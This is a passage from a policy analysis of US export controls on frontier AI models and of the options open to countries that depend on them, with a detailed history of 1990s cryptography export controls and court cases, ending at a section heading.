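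The controls cost Nvidia money as well. It earned $12 billion to $15 billion from H20 sales to China in 2024, roughly a tenth of its revenue, and wrote off $5.5 billion when the US government stopped the sales in April 2025, a decision it reversed that July. But lost sales do the least damage when a company cannot meet demand, because it can sell to other customers instead. The same applies to an AI developer short of computing power. If Anthropic turns away a Chinese customer, for example, it can use that capacity to serve a German one.

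### Who uses Chinese models?

Graylin and Rosenwasser write that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to "roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models" in 2026. OpenRouter is a service that lets software developers reach many companies' models through one account.

The starting figure fits a December 2025 study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which measured Chinese open-weight models' share of all traffic. That share was 1.2 per cent in its lowest week, averaged about 13 per cent over the year and reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks. The 61 per cent is a share of the top models' traffic only, so comparing it with the starting figure exaggerates the rise. If the top models carried 60 per cent of all traffic, for instance, 61 per cent of that would be about 37 per cent of the total. Smaller Chinese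 models would add to this.

OpenRouter's data show real use over time and what developers choose when switching is easy. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly and companies that buy from a developer or a large cloud provider, which probably makes American models look less popular than they are. But they leave out everyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines too, which has the opposite effect.

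The platform counts tokens, which are a poor guide to revenue. If Chinese models handled 61 per cent of the tokens at $1 per million and American models handled the rest at $10, the Chinese models would earn less than 14 per cent of the revenue. This matters for diffusion, which relies on foreign sales to fund development, because a developer that gives its weights away can gain many users but little income.

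Downloads are another common measure. Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face over a year, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried by Guangming Online. This shows that Chinese developers are strong among open models, but it does not measure their position against Claude or GPT, which nobody can download. Nor do downloads measure use, since one download may serve a million users or none.

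OpenRouter's existence also counts against diffusion's assumption that selling models to customers makes them dependent on the supplier. A developer who can change supplier by editing the name of a model in a program depends little on any one of them. But switching would be much harder for a company that has fine-tuned a model, tested it on its production line and trained its staff to use it.

### What customers did after June 2026

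The day after Fable 5 went offline, Z.AI released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised access without borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana promoted its model as free from the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. They may be right about the marketing, but competitive models take time to build, so these products must have been nearly ready before the order. The advertisements show what sellers thought customers feared, but they aren't evidence of sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but both countries had already adopted it in 2025.

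The evidence on purchases is mixed. According to investors, Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June and then rebounded, so customers did not leave permanently in large numbers. TechCentral.ie's *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (2026), which summarises a CNBC report, says large technology companies were attracted to Chinese models because they were open and cost less, advantages that existed before the order. Some customers may also have kept Claude but added a second supplier, which would make them less dependent on Anthropic but hardly show in its revenue.

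American companies want to keep using Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and others signed a letter against broad restrictions on open-weight ones, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that run these models and Microsoft rents out computers, so both gain when their customers can choose a free model.

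The administration was considering action against the Chinese developers at the time. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thought the administration seemed certain to protect investment in American models by putting some of these developers on the Entity List, a list of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. A listing would make it harder for those developers to get chips, but would not by itself stop an American company from running weights it had already downloaded.

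### Foreign researchers

Rozenshtein warns that controls based on nationality could shut out a laboratory's own researchers, which matters more if many of them are foreign. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. They cite the research group MacroPolo, which recorded where researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, took their first degrees. The two-thirds figure matches MacroPolo's results for the 2019 conference. In its update for 2022, the share with foreign first degrees was about 63 per cent.

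Graylin and Rosenwasser overstate the effect of a ban on foreign nationals when they conclude that it locks most of the laboratories' engineers out of their own models. Many people with foreign degrees have since become American citizens or permanent residents, and the deemed-export rule covers neither group. Their figure of up to 70 per cent of technical staff at leading laboratories being born abroad also includes many such people.

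A laboratory would struggle if even a fifth of its researchers could not work with its main model. A government can avoid this by restricting foreign companies and exempting the laboratory's own staff, as the Commerce Department eventually did for Mythos 5.

### How much is a lead worth?

Withholding the best model protects an industrial lead only to the extent that firms can do more with it than with the next best model. Most well-known studies of AI and productivity compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they don't measure this difference.

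*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of more than 5,000 customer-support workers, found that an AI assistant helped them resolve about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and that beginners gained the most. In a 2025 trial by the research organisation METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. METR said in 2026 that newer tools had probably reversed this result, but that the effect had become hard to measure because many programmers did not want to work without AI.

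*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a well-known study of industrial research, reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials. In 2025 MIT, where the author had been a student, said it had no confidence in the data.

The advantage gained by withholding a model depends on what rivals can use instead. Suppose the newest model lets a manufacturer's engineers do 20 per cent more work an hour, a rival's older model lets its engineers do 15 per cent more, and this kind of work makes up a tenth of each company's costs. The newest model would give the manufacturer a cost advantage of about 1.7 per cent of its total costs over a rival with no AI, but only about 0.4 per cent over a rival with the older model. Withholding the newest model would therefore give a much larger advantage if the older model could not do the work at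 all.

Averages can also understate the value of a lead in a race. If two drug companies are looking for the same molecule, the one that finds it a month earlier may get the patent and the other may get nothing. A country with many such industries has more reason to keep the best models at home.

Amodei argues that AI can speed up its own development, which makes a small lead more important because it could grow. But an AI company gets this benefit by using its newest model in its own laboratory, whether or not it also sells the model to an engineer in Penang. Her payments help fund the next model. Refusing to sell to her protects the company's lead only if she, or somebody using her account, would otherwise distil the model.

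## What can countries that rely on foreign models do?

The European Union has about 450 million people and its own AI law, but little say over who may use the strongest American models. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June 2026, but the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait about three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). On 10 September, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had the model after "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and was testing it. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), an AFP story, doesn't mention a date by which Anthropic had promised access or any permitted use beyond testing.

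The wait probably harmed Europe less than it seems. ENISA already had access to OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, and Project Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries. But ENISA missed the first weeks, when early access is most useful. Testing a model helps the EU judge what attackers may soon be able to do, but vulnerable software, such as that in a Portuguese hospital, still has to be repaired.

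### Asking to be a trusted partner

Howard Lutnick offered privileged access for "trusted partners" at the G7 summit in France, days after the order that took Fable 5 offline. European politicians did not welcome the offer. Regnier said the Anthropic case underlined Europe's need for technological sovereignty. CEPA reports that Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, objected to relying on "access that can be switched off overnight by a foreign government".

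As far as is publicly known, the proposal has not produced a list of trusted countries or conditions for joining one. Allies have instead gained access case by case. American officials help review applications for Anthropic's highest tier, so a Spanish electricity company that wants to test its grid with Mythos must satisfy them as well as Anthropic.

The same issue came up before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Drawing on a Politico report, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that European allies were clamouring for Mythos, but that only a few countries, including Britain, had initially been allowed to evaluate it. She expected the subject to barely come up in the summit's official business. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. Moving first is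 hard when another government decides the order in which allies get access.

### The argument of "Sovereign by necessity?"

*Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026), by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey, begins its argument with defence. If frontier models become important for finding security flaws and investigating attacks, a country without them will be worse at protecting its hospitals and power stations. The June order showed that the United States can withdraw these models in days, without exempting its allies. Attackers can use open-weight models or register accounts under false names. A country may therefore lose a model it needs for defence and still face attackers with something nearly as good.

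Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country could build its own frontier model. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs as much electricity as a small city. A country with the money would still lack the experience of the leading laboratories. They conclude that no country besides the United States and China is credibly on course for an independent frontier model.

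They also doubt that national data centres give much independence. In an index from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. A government that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre, but fills it with American chips, depends on the chip supplier instead of the cloud provider.

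Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a country aim for assured access to good enough models, a fallback that it controls, and people who can test and run both. They estimate that this would cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Their figures are rough orders of magnitude, since some come from consultants' websites and blogs. But even large errors would not change the conclusion for a small country, because the gap between millions and many billions is so wide.

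The urgency is more debatable. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses, and that a poor country would get more protection from fixing those than from training a model. They call the danger of a cut-off "prospective rather than immediate". Critics might add that open-weight models keep improving and that people will get around American controls. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that a restriction which eventually fails can still do harm for months. This reply is good if the leading models keep pulling ahead in that time, but weaker if progress slows.

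### Four responses compared

| Response | Cost | Delay | Protection against a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a frontier model | Tens to hundreds of billions of dollars | Several years | Strong once built, but the country still needs imported chips |
| Run open-weight models at home | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Months, if chips are available | Strong for models already downloaded, none for later ones |
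| Secure access by treaty or contract | Fees and political concessions | Months or years of talks | Weak unless the supplier's government is bound too |
| Bargain with scarce assets | Lost sales and possible retaliation | Short if the country already has the asset | Depends on whether the threat is believable |

### Building a frontier model

The EU is trying a modest version of the first response. The Commission chose a consortium called Europa, led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model that covers all 24 official EU languages, according to heise's *400B Parameter Model*. The planned model has 400 billion weights, a seventh as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro, though the number of weights is only a rough guide to ability. Europe's budgets are also small. OpenEuroLLM, another EU-backed project, had €37.4 million to share among 20 institutions and companies, according to ITPro's *European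 AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. That is a small fraction of the cost of a leading model.

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has proposed a much larger project, in which a group of allied democracies would build their own frontier models. According to Reed, Leicht estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) projected that Chinese companies would spend nearly $100 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025 and American companies more than $300 billion, so the coalition would have outspent Chinese companies that year but not American ones.

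It would also start far behind. The same document put American computing power in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, against 79,000 for the other six G7 countries together. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have fewer chips in total than the single American site Colossus 2 has now.

A country with less money can wait for costs to fall. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research suggesting that better algorithms halve the computing needed for the same ability about every eight months. At that rate, a country would have to wait about 27 months (3.3 halvings) to match a model with a tenth of the original computing. Better chips and distillation would shorten the wait, but the leaders would also have advanced in the meantime. Andreas Liebl, a German AI executive, puts Europe's large providers roughly a year behind and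 wants Europe to concentrate on access to foreign models for now, according to The Recursive's *Back Europe's AI frontrunners and create a pull effect for everyone else*.

An essay in Lawfare suggests a cheaper goal, "AI latency". The idea comes from nuclear strategy, where a country can deter others by being able to make a bomb fairly quickly without owning one. A country with AI latency would keep the people and computing power needed to build a strong model if it lost access to foreign ones. This could make a long cut-off less attractive to Washington, but it would not give a hospital an immediate replacement for a model it lost.

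### Running open-weight models at home

A country needs to have a model before that emergency happens. Britain has made some progress towards this. It has committed £2 billion to expanding public computing power twentyfold by 2030, and its public AI capacity grew from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second) within a year of its January 2025 plan. A group of British companies is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol. Isambard draws about 5 megawatts of power and a single frontier training cluster draws some 25 to 35 times as much, but Britain does not need a cluster that size to run a finished model developed elsewhere.

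Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips for running Kimi K3. At the late-October rental price of $7.72 an hour for an Nvidia B300, 64 chips would cost about $4.3 million a year. A government would need several such systems to serve many users, and would do better to own them than to rent them abroad, but most countries could afford this.

The fallback would be weaker for security work. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 took over AISI's 32-step simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. In 41 tests of exploit-building, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes. But a security team does not need the best model to sort through its logs or review ordinary code.

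No government can switch off model weights that an organisation has already downloaded, but the United States can withhold the chips needed to run them, and China can withhold Kimi K3's successors. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to store the weights themselves, have enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. They would also like each organisation to use two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, though a German arms manufacturer, for example, may reasonably prefer not to.

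### Getting a guarantee

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, emphasises guaranteed access to foreign models more than building European ones, because of the cost. Chatham House advises countries to offer frontier companies specialised capabilities in return for long-term access. Forethought's *How can the middle powers avoid getting* says countries should insist on the same commercial terms as American customers.

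A contract with Anthropic could stop the company from raising its price or favouring another customer, but it could not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because Anthropic faced criminal penalties if it disobeyed the US government. Any guarantee of access therefore has to come from that government. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest terms like those countries negotiate for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exemptions for allies and a remedy if the US breaks its promise.

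The United Arab Emirates has come closest to securing access through investment. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and has an agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus. In return, it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The agreement mainly covers chips and data centres, so it is not a test of how well guaranteed access to models would work. Still, the June order made no exception for the Emirates, which is discouraging for countries with less to offer.

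### Bargaining with scarce assets

A promise is more reliable if breaking it would harm whoever made it. In *The Future’s Not Set*, guywj describes a coalition that the investor Judith Dada proposed after the Fable shutdown, in which countries would negotiate together for access to American models. The Netherlands would contribute ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korea would bring memory chips, Japan other chip-making equipment, Canada and Norway energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise.

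China has shown that this kind of pressure can work. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets in cars and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven of them. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a deal that restored rare earth shipments. But China was willing to hurt its own exporters and had little American protection to lose, whereas the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence and ASML relies on American components.

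Washington also wants a say over these assets. A bill in Congress to extend American restrictions on Dutch and Japanese chip-making machines has angered both governments, according to CEPA. But the United States has also said openly that it needs what allies have. Its Pax Silica initiative, announced in December 2025, offers them American software and AI infrastructure in exchange for access to their chip-making, minerals and advanced production, according to Leicht's *Forging a Pax Silica*.

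### Leicht and Caffarra on Europe's factories

Germany's industrial data is the most disputed item on Dada's list. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argued that middle powers could compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their economies. Leicht's later essay "Alliance Engine" develops this into a plan. American laboratories would supply the models, and European manufacturers the production data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax their rules on industrial data. Europe would share in the growth and gain leverage over American companies, which would be reluctant to lose such valuable partners.

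Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who wants Europe to build its own computing infrastructure, calls this "vassalage". *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) quotes Leicht's claim that integration protects both sides because neither can expropriate the other. Caffarra thinks the manufacturer would be trapped. To be useful throughout a factory, a model would have to take in trade secrets, customer contracts, prices and profit margins. After a few years the company could hardly operate without it, while the laboratory would have many other customers.

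In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) compares this with app stores. Millions of apps depend on two stores, which need apps but not any particular one. She also objects to calling Europe a "middle power". Weder di Mauro (2026), an economist writing in an IMF magazine, finds the term puzzling too, since Europe's economy is ten times the size of Canada's and comparable to America's.

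An invented example shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose an American model is worth €10 million a year to a factory, and an open-weight model that the factory could run itself is worth €7 million after costs. Before the factory commits itself, it would pay at most €3 million a year for the American model. Suppose that switching later would cost €12 million in retraining, testing and lost production, or €4 million a year spread over three years. The laboratory can then charge more:

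highest yearly fee = value of the American model − value of the alternative + yearly cost of switching

That comes to 10 − 7 + 4 = €7 million. If the factory had designed its systems so that switching cost only €1.5 million, the limit would be €4.5 million.

Integration can weaken the customer's position, as Caffarra argues, but she goes too far in saying that an integrated factory has no alternative. She points out that open-weight models have come much closer to the frontier, and manufacturers such as BOE already build on them. She also says that contracts are almost never enforceable in the long term, though companies rely on long contracts for gas and aircraft engines.

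Leicht's plan has a different weakness. The Netherlands can refuse to ship the next machine, but a manufacturer can withhold only new data, which may be worth less each year. It cannot take back data that a laboratory has already learned from. And even an American laboratory that badly wanted to keep its European partners would not be the one to decide whether to cut them off, as Anthropic found in June.

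His case is strongest if the newest models become far better than anything Europe can run itself. If the open-weight model in the example were worth only €1 million, the factory would have little choice but to pay for the American one, and refusing to integrate it would mean losing business to a competitor in Ohio. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also describes industrial AI as the most realistic opening for middle powers, but says they should keep enough "portability" to change suppliers. A manufacturer could let an American model advise on production while keeping its data in its own format and a tested open-weight model in reserve. This would cost it some money every year.

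## What did export controls on cryptography achieve?

Foreign customers of American software companies faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when the United States stopped most of them from buying strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with a secret number, called a key, can read it. It protects bank transfers and medical records but also hides the plans of armies and terrorists.

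According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study requested by Congress, the controls were meant to delay the spread of strong encryption abroad, so that American spies could go on reading foreign messages. They were also meant to help the government learn what companies were building, because anyone who wanted a licence had to explain the product. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access to many messages in the long run. A fair test of the policy is therefore how long it delayed that loss, weighed against its drawbacks.

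### Why encryption counted as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so American law treated it as a weapon. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, describe how this changed in the 1970s. IBM designed a cipher that the government adopted in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first meeting to agree on a key. (Whitfield Diffie was one of the inventors, and both he and Susan Landau were critics of the export controls.)

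The NSA first hoped for legal limits on research. A committee set up to study the problem proposed only that researchers voluntarily show their papers to the agency before publishing. The government then concentrated on exports, which it already had the power to restrict.

Classifying cryptography as a munition gave officials much more freedom than the dual-use rules did. An exporter of munitions needed a licence from the State Department for a named product and customer. The department could refuse for secret reasons, did not have to consider whether the customer could buy the same thing elsewhere, and did not have to defend its decision in court. Under the dual-use rules, the Commerce Department had to consider foreign supply and decide within 120 days.

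Officials made exceptions for banks abroad, which could buy encryption of any strength for financial transactions, and for American companies, which could usually get licences for their foreign branches. For everyone else, the government tried to separate civilian products from military ones by the strength of their encryption. This worked badly because, as Diffie and Landau point out, a cipher that can protect a billion-dollar transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

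### What 40 and 56 bits meant

A key is a string of bits, each of which is either 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. If a cipher has no other weakness, an attacker has to try keys until one works:

time to try every key = 2^(number of bits) ÷ keys tried per second

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to allow easy export of mass-market programs with 40-bit keys. The National Research Council found no technical analysis behind that number and thought it was probably a political compromise.

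People outside government soon showed how weak a 40-bit key was. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used about 120 workstations and a few larger computers to find one in eight days. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same with a single $83,000 computer, which could have tried every key in 15 days. A 56-bit key, the length DES used, has 65,536 times as many possibilities, so the student's computer would have needed about 2,750 years to try them all.

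DES was less safe than that suggested, because the student had used a general-purpose computer. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and its partners finished a machine with more than 1,800 custom chips built only to test DES keys. EFF put its cost at less than $250,000 and its speed at over 88 billion keys a second. Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed*, a page by the machine's builders, confirms the cost and gives speeds of 90 to 92 billion keys a second.

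| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 million billion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 120 billion billion years |

EFF's machine found the key in a public contest after 56 hours, by luck having searched only about a quarter of the possible keys. In January 1999 the machine and nearly 100,000 personal computers, working together, found another key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to EFF's *Cracking DES*.

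Even 40-bit encryption would have hindered the NSA's interception if enough people had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether a message is worth keeping. A machine that takes 12 seconds to try every key can do so for only about 7,000 messages a day, a tiny share of the world's traffic. The agency could read almost any 40-bit message it picked out, but its interception system depended on most people not encrypting at all.

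### PGP and the Clipper chip

In 1991 an American programmer, Philip Zimmermann, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies quickly reached other countries over the internet, and a federal grand jury investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the law. In 1995 MIT Press printed PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. Anyone abroad could buy the book, scan it and have a working program.

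The government did not try to stop the book, and the investigation ended in January 1996 without charges. Diffie and Landau suggest that the two were connected, because prosecuting Zimmermann would have invited the argument that the Constitution protected his code as it protects a book. This is plausible, but the government never explained its decision, and it may also have doubted that it could prove who had sent the program abroad.

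Meanwhile, the government was trying to make strong encryption that it could still read. The Clipper chip, announced in 1993, would encrypt telephone calls with 80-bit keys, which allowed about 17 million times as many possible keys as DES. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in.

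Few people bought the Clipper chip. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could forge the data investigators needed to identify the chip, and so keep the strong encryption while bypassing the key escrow. Foreign buyers also objected that the American government would hold the keys.

Officials then used export licences to promote the same idea. In 1995 they offered easier export of 64-bit software if an approved party held the keys in escrow. In late 1996 they offered to let companies export DES fairly freely for two years if they promised to develop "key recovery", a new name for much the same thing. The government dropped this condition for 56-bit products in September 1998, two months after EFF had shown that a small non-profit could break their encryption.

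### The 1996 report and the move to Commerce

The National Research Council's committee concluded that the benefits of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Thirteen of its 16 members had security clearances, and Diffie and Landau write that many opponents of the controls had expected it to side with the government. The cleared members also concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without seeing the secret evidence.

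The National Research Council's committee wanted to loosen the export controls but keep some of them. Its main recommendations on exports were that companies should be able to export 56-bit DES easily and that the government should raise this limit as technology improved. Exporters would have to give the government full technical details of their products. Approved foreign companies could also buy stronger products if they agreed to hand over decrypted information in response to lawful requests. The committee thought that encryption would spread whatever the government did, but that keeping some controls would "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

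President Clinton moved export licensing for civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department in late 1996. The change was a smaller concession than it sounded. Dual-use exports normally faced lighter rules, but the licensing staff moved too, and the new rules denied encryption several exemptions that applied to other software, including those for programs already public or available from foreign suppliers. Officials had 90 days to decide on an application or refer it to the president, who had no deadline.

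The rules also treated printed and electronic code differently. A professor could print encryption source code in a book and mail it to Berlin without a licence, but putting the same code on a website counted as an export unless the professor took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it.

### What the courts held

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, had written a short encryption program called Snuffle, partly to make a political point. The rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which turn any text into a short fixed-length code, and Snuffle showed how to build encryption out of a hash function. The State Department told him in effect that he needed a licence to publish the program, his instructions for it and his academic paper, though it later relented on the paper. He sued in February 1995.

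Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code was speech, and later that both the State Department's rules and the Commerce Department's replacements were unconstitutional. The government appealed, and on 6 May 1999 two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with her on narrower grounds in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, as mathematicians use equations. The rules therefore made scientists ask permission before they spoke, which American courts rarely allow. Officials could refuse for almost any reason related to national security or foreign policy, they could delay a decision indefinitely, and no court could review the result.

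The government argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can direct a computer. The majority replied that speech is still protected when it has a practical use. The third judge, Thomas Nelson, thought most people exported encryption code to use it rather than discuss it. In his view, Bernstein could challenge how the rules applied to his own work, but not the whole licensing system.

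This opinion is no longer law, though people still cite it as proof that code is speech. On 30 September 1999 the court voted to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) records. The rehearing never took place. The government changed the rules first, and the case went back to Judge Patel. In July 2003 she ruled for the government because Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

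The ruling in the other important appeal still stands. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department said he could export a printed chapter containing such code but might need a licence for the electronic version. The trial judge ruled against him, holding that the code was mainly functional and did not qualify as protected speech.

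The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) reversed that decision. It held that the Constitution does protect source code, but that national security can justify restricting it only if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court had too little evidence to decide whether the encryption rules met this test, and the rules had just changed, so it sent the case back. Neither court decided whether object code is speech, so neither ruling would automatically protect an AI model's weights.

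### The rules since 2000

The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Key length stopped being the main test. A company could export a widely sold product after one government review, or after 30 days if it had heard nothing. People who put free source code online only had to notify the Commerce Department. In July, after the European Union had ended most of its own controls on trade with allies, the United States stopped requiring licences for encryption exports to the EU and several other friendly countries.

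Diffie and Landau call the new rules an almost complete capitulation, but also a clever compromise. The rules kept tighter controls on many sales to foreign governments and on equipment for protecting national communications systems, which are the main targets of American interception.

Some controls remain. Encryption with keys longer than 56 bits is still on the Commerce Department's control list, although most companies can export it without a licence if they classify the product correctly and, in some cases, submit it for review or file a yearly report. Since 2021, people who publish source code that uses standard methods have not had to notify the department. Exporters still need licences for embargoed countries and for selling certain network equipment and code-breaking tools to many foreign governments. Encryption designed specifically for military use is still controlled as a munition.

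### Why the government gave way

Free copying weakened the controls early, but it cannot explain why the government held out for almost nine years after PGP became available abroad in 1991. Downloaded programs were awkward to use and came without support, so most businesses preferred the encryption built into products they already had. Copying became a greater problem for the controls in the late 1990s, when more businesses adopted open-source software. If an open-source operating system was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves.

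Foreign supply added to the pressure to relax the controls. In 1998 the US government persuaded the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group, to exempt mass-market encryption only up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control anything stronger. But in 1999 a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, an American-led interception network, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying on their companies. This gave them more reason to want strong encryption and less reason to help the United States restrict it. The EU relaxed its own controls in June 2000, which explains the American changes that July but not those in January.

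Commercial demand was probably the strongest cause. The internet gave millions of people a reason to send card numbers and business secrets over public networks. Customers expected 128-bit keys, which cost no more to provide than short ones. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. The American military also wanted to buy cheap commercial products with good security, but companies had little reason to make them if they could not export them.

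These companies took their complaints to Congress. By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had passed all five House committees that considered it. Vice President Al Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley. On 16 September he announced that the administration would relax the rules itself, which let it keep control of the details.

The lawsuits helped too. Gore spoke four months after the *Bernstein* ruling, and changing the rules spared the government a possible defeat in the Supreme Court. That risk may explain why the new rules were so lenient on free source code, but it doesn't explain as well why they also freed commercial products, which companies usually sell as object code.

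### Did the controls buy time?

The government had a serious case for the controls. A State Department official told the court in *Bernstein* that encryption could hide foreign military communications and the messages of terrorists and drug smugglers. The controls could help even if some of these targets obtained encryption, because the NSA could still gather intelligence from those that went on using ordinary telephones and unprotected email.

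The National Research Council agreed that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption worldwide. The controls clearly limited foreign sales of American products with encryption, at a time when American companies made more than half of the world's information technology sales and few foreign companies offered popular programs with encryption built in. The FBI told the committee that the controls might have slowed the spread of encryption inside the United States as well. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, write that the policy "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years.

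For much of that time the controls succeeded easily because few civilians wanted encryption. It is hard to tell how much they achieved once demand appeared. In 1996 Americans could legally buy any encryption, but few used it, which suggests that many foreigners would not have used it even without the controls. The comparison is imperfect because the controls also weakened the products available to Americans. The committee thought that both the controls and a lack of interest in security had limited the use of encryption.

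As a rough estimate, export controls delayed strong encryption in web browsers by about four years for ordinary users outside the United States. By early 1996 Americans could buy a boxed version of Netscape, the leading browser, with 128-bit keys, while the version that foreigners could download had 40-bit keys. Most foreign customers had to wait until about 2000 for the stronger version, though some banks got stronger versions earlier and anyone determined enough could use the encryption program PGP.

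The controls were least effective against the most dangerous targets. Major powers designed their own encryption, and some foreign targets already used systems that nobody could practically break. Smaller companies and poorer governments were less likely to develop their own encryption, so their messages probably stayed readable for longer.

### What the delay cost

Companies complained most about lost sales. One industry survey counted $160 million in known losses in 1993, and a trade group said $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. But the National Research Council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. Nobody could easily tell whether a French company that bought a German program wanted better encryption, a lower price or a manual in French. It was also unclear how much of the price to count as a loss when a company lost the sale of a whole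 office system because of its encryption.

By March 1996 the security company Trusted Information Systems had counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide, hundreds of them foreign. The committee read the manuals and brochures for some of the foreign products and found serious mistakes. One British program, for example, accepted a key of one character. The committee had no reason to think the American equivalents were safer. But most of the foreign products only did encryption, so they were poor substitutes for a browser or an office program with encryption built in. The greater danger was that foreign companies would learn to make such programs too, and that customers who had switched to them would not come back.

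The damage to security is easier to show. Making, selling and supporting two versions of a program was expensive, so many companies sold the weak one everywhere. Most American Netscape users downloaded the browser and so got the 40-bit export version, although the law allowed them stronger encryption. In 1996, the Malaysian engineer and many of her competitors in Ohio would have had the same weak browser.

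The export rules also left American companies with partners abroad exposed. Intruders at one multinational's customer-support office in China copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have protected the computer files, but the rules had hampered its use there because a Chinese company owned the site. Another American company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices, although its government contacts had said approval would be a formality.

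The licensing system also discouraged criticism. Several companies would speak to the committee only in confidence because they feared that officials would hold complaints against them when they next applied for a license.

### FREAK and Logjam

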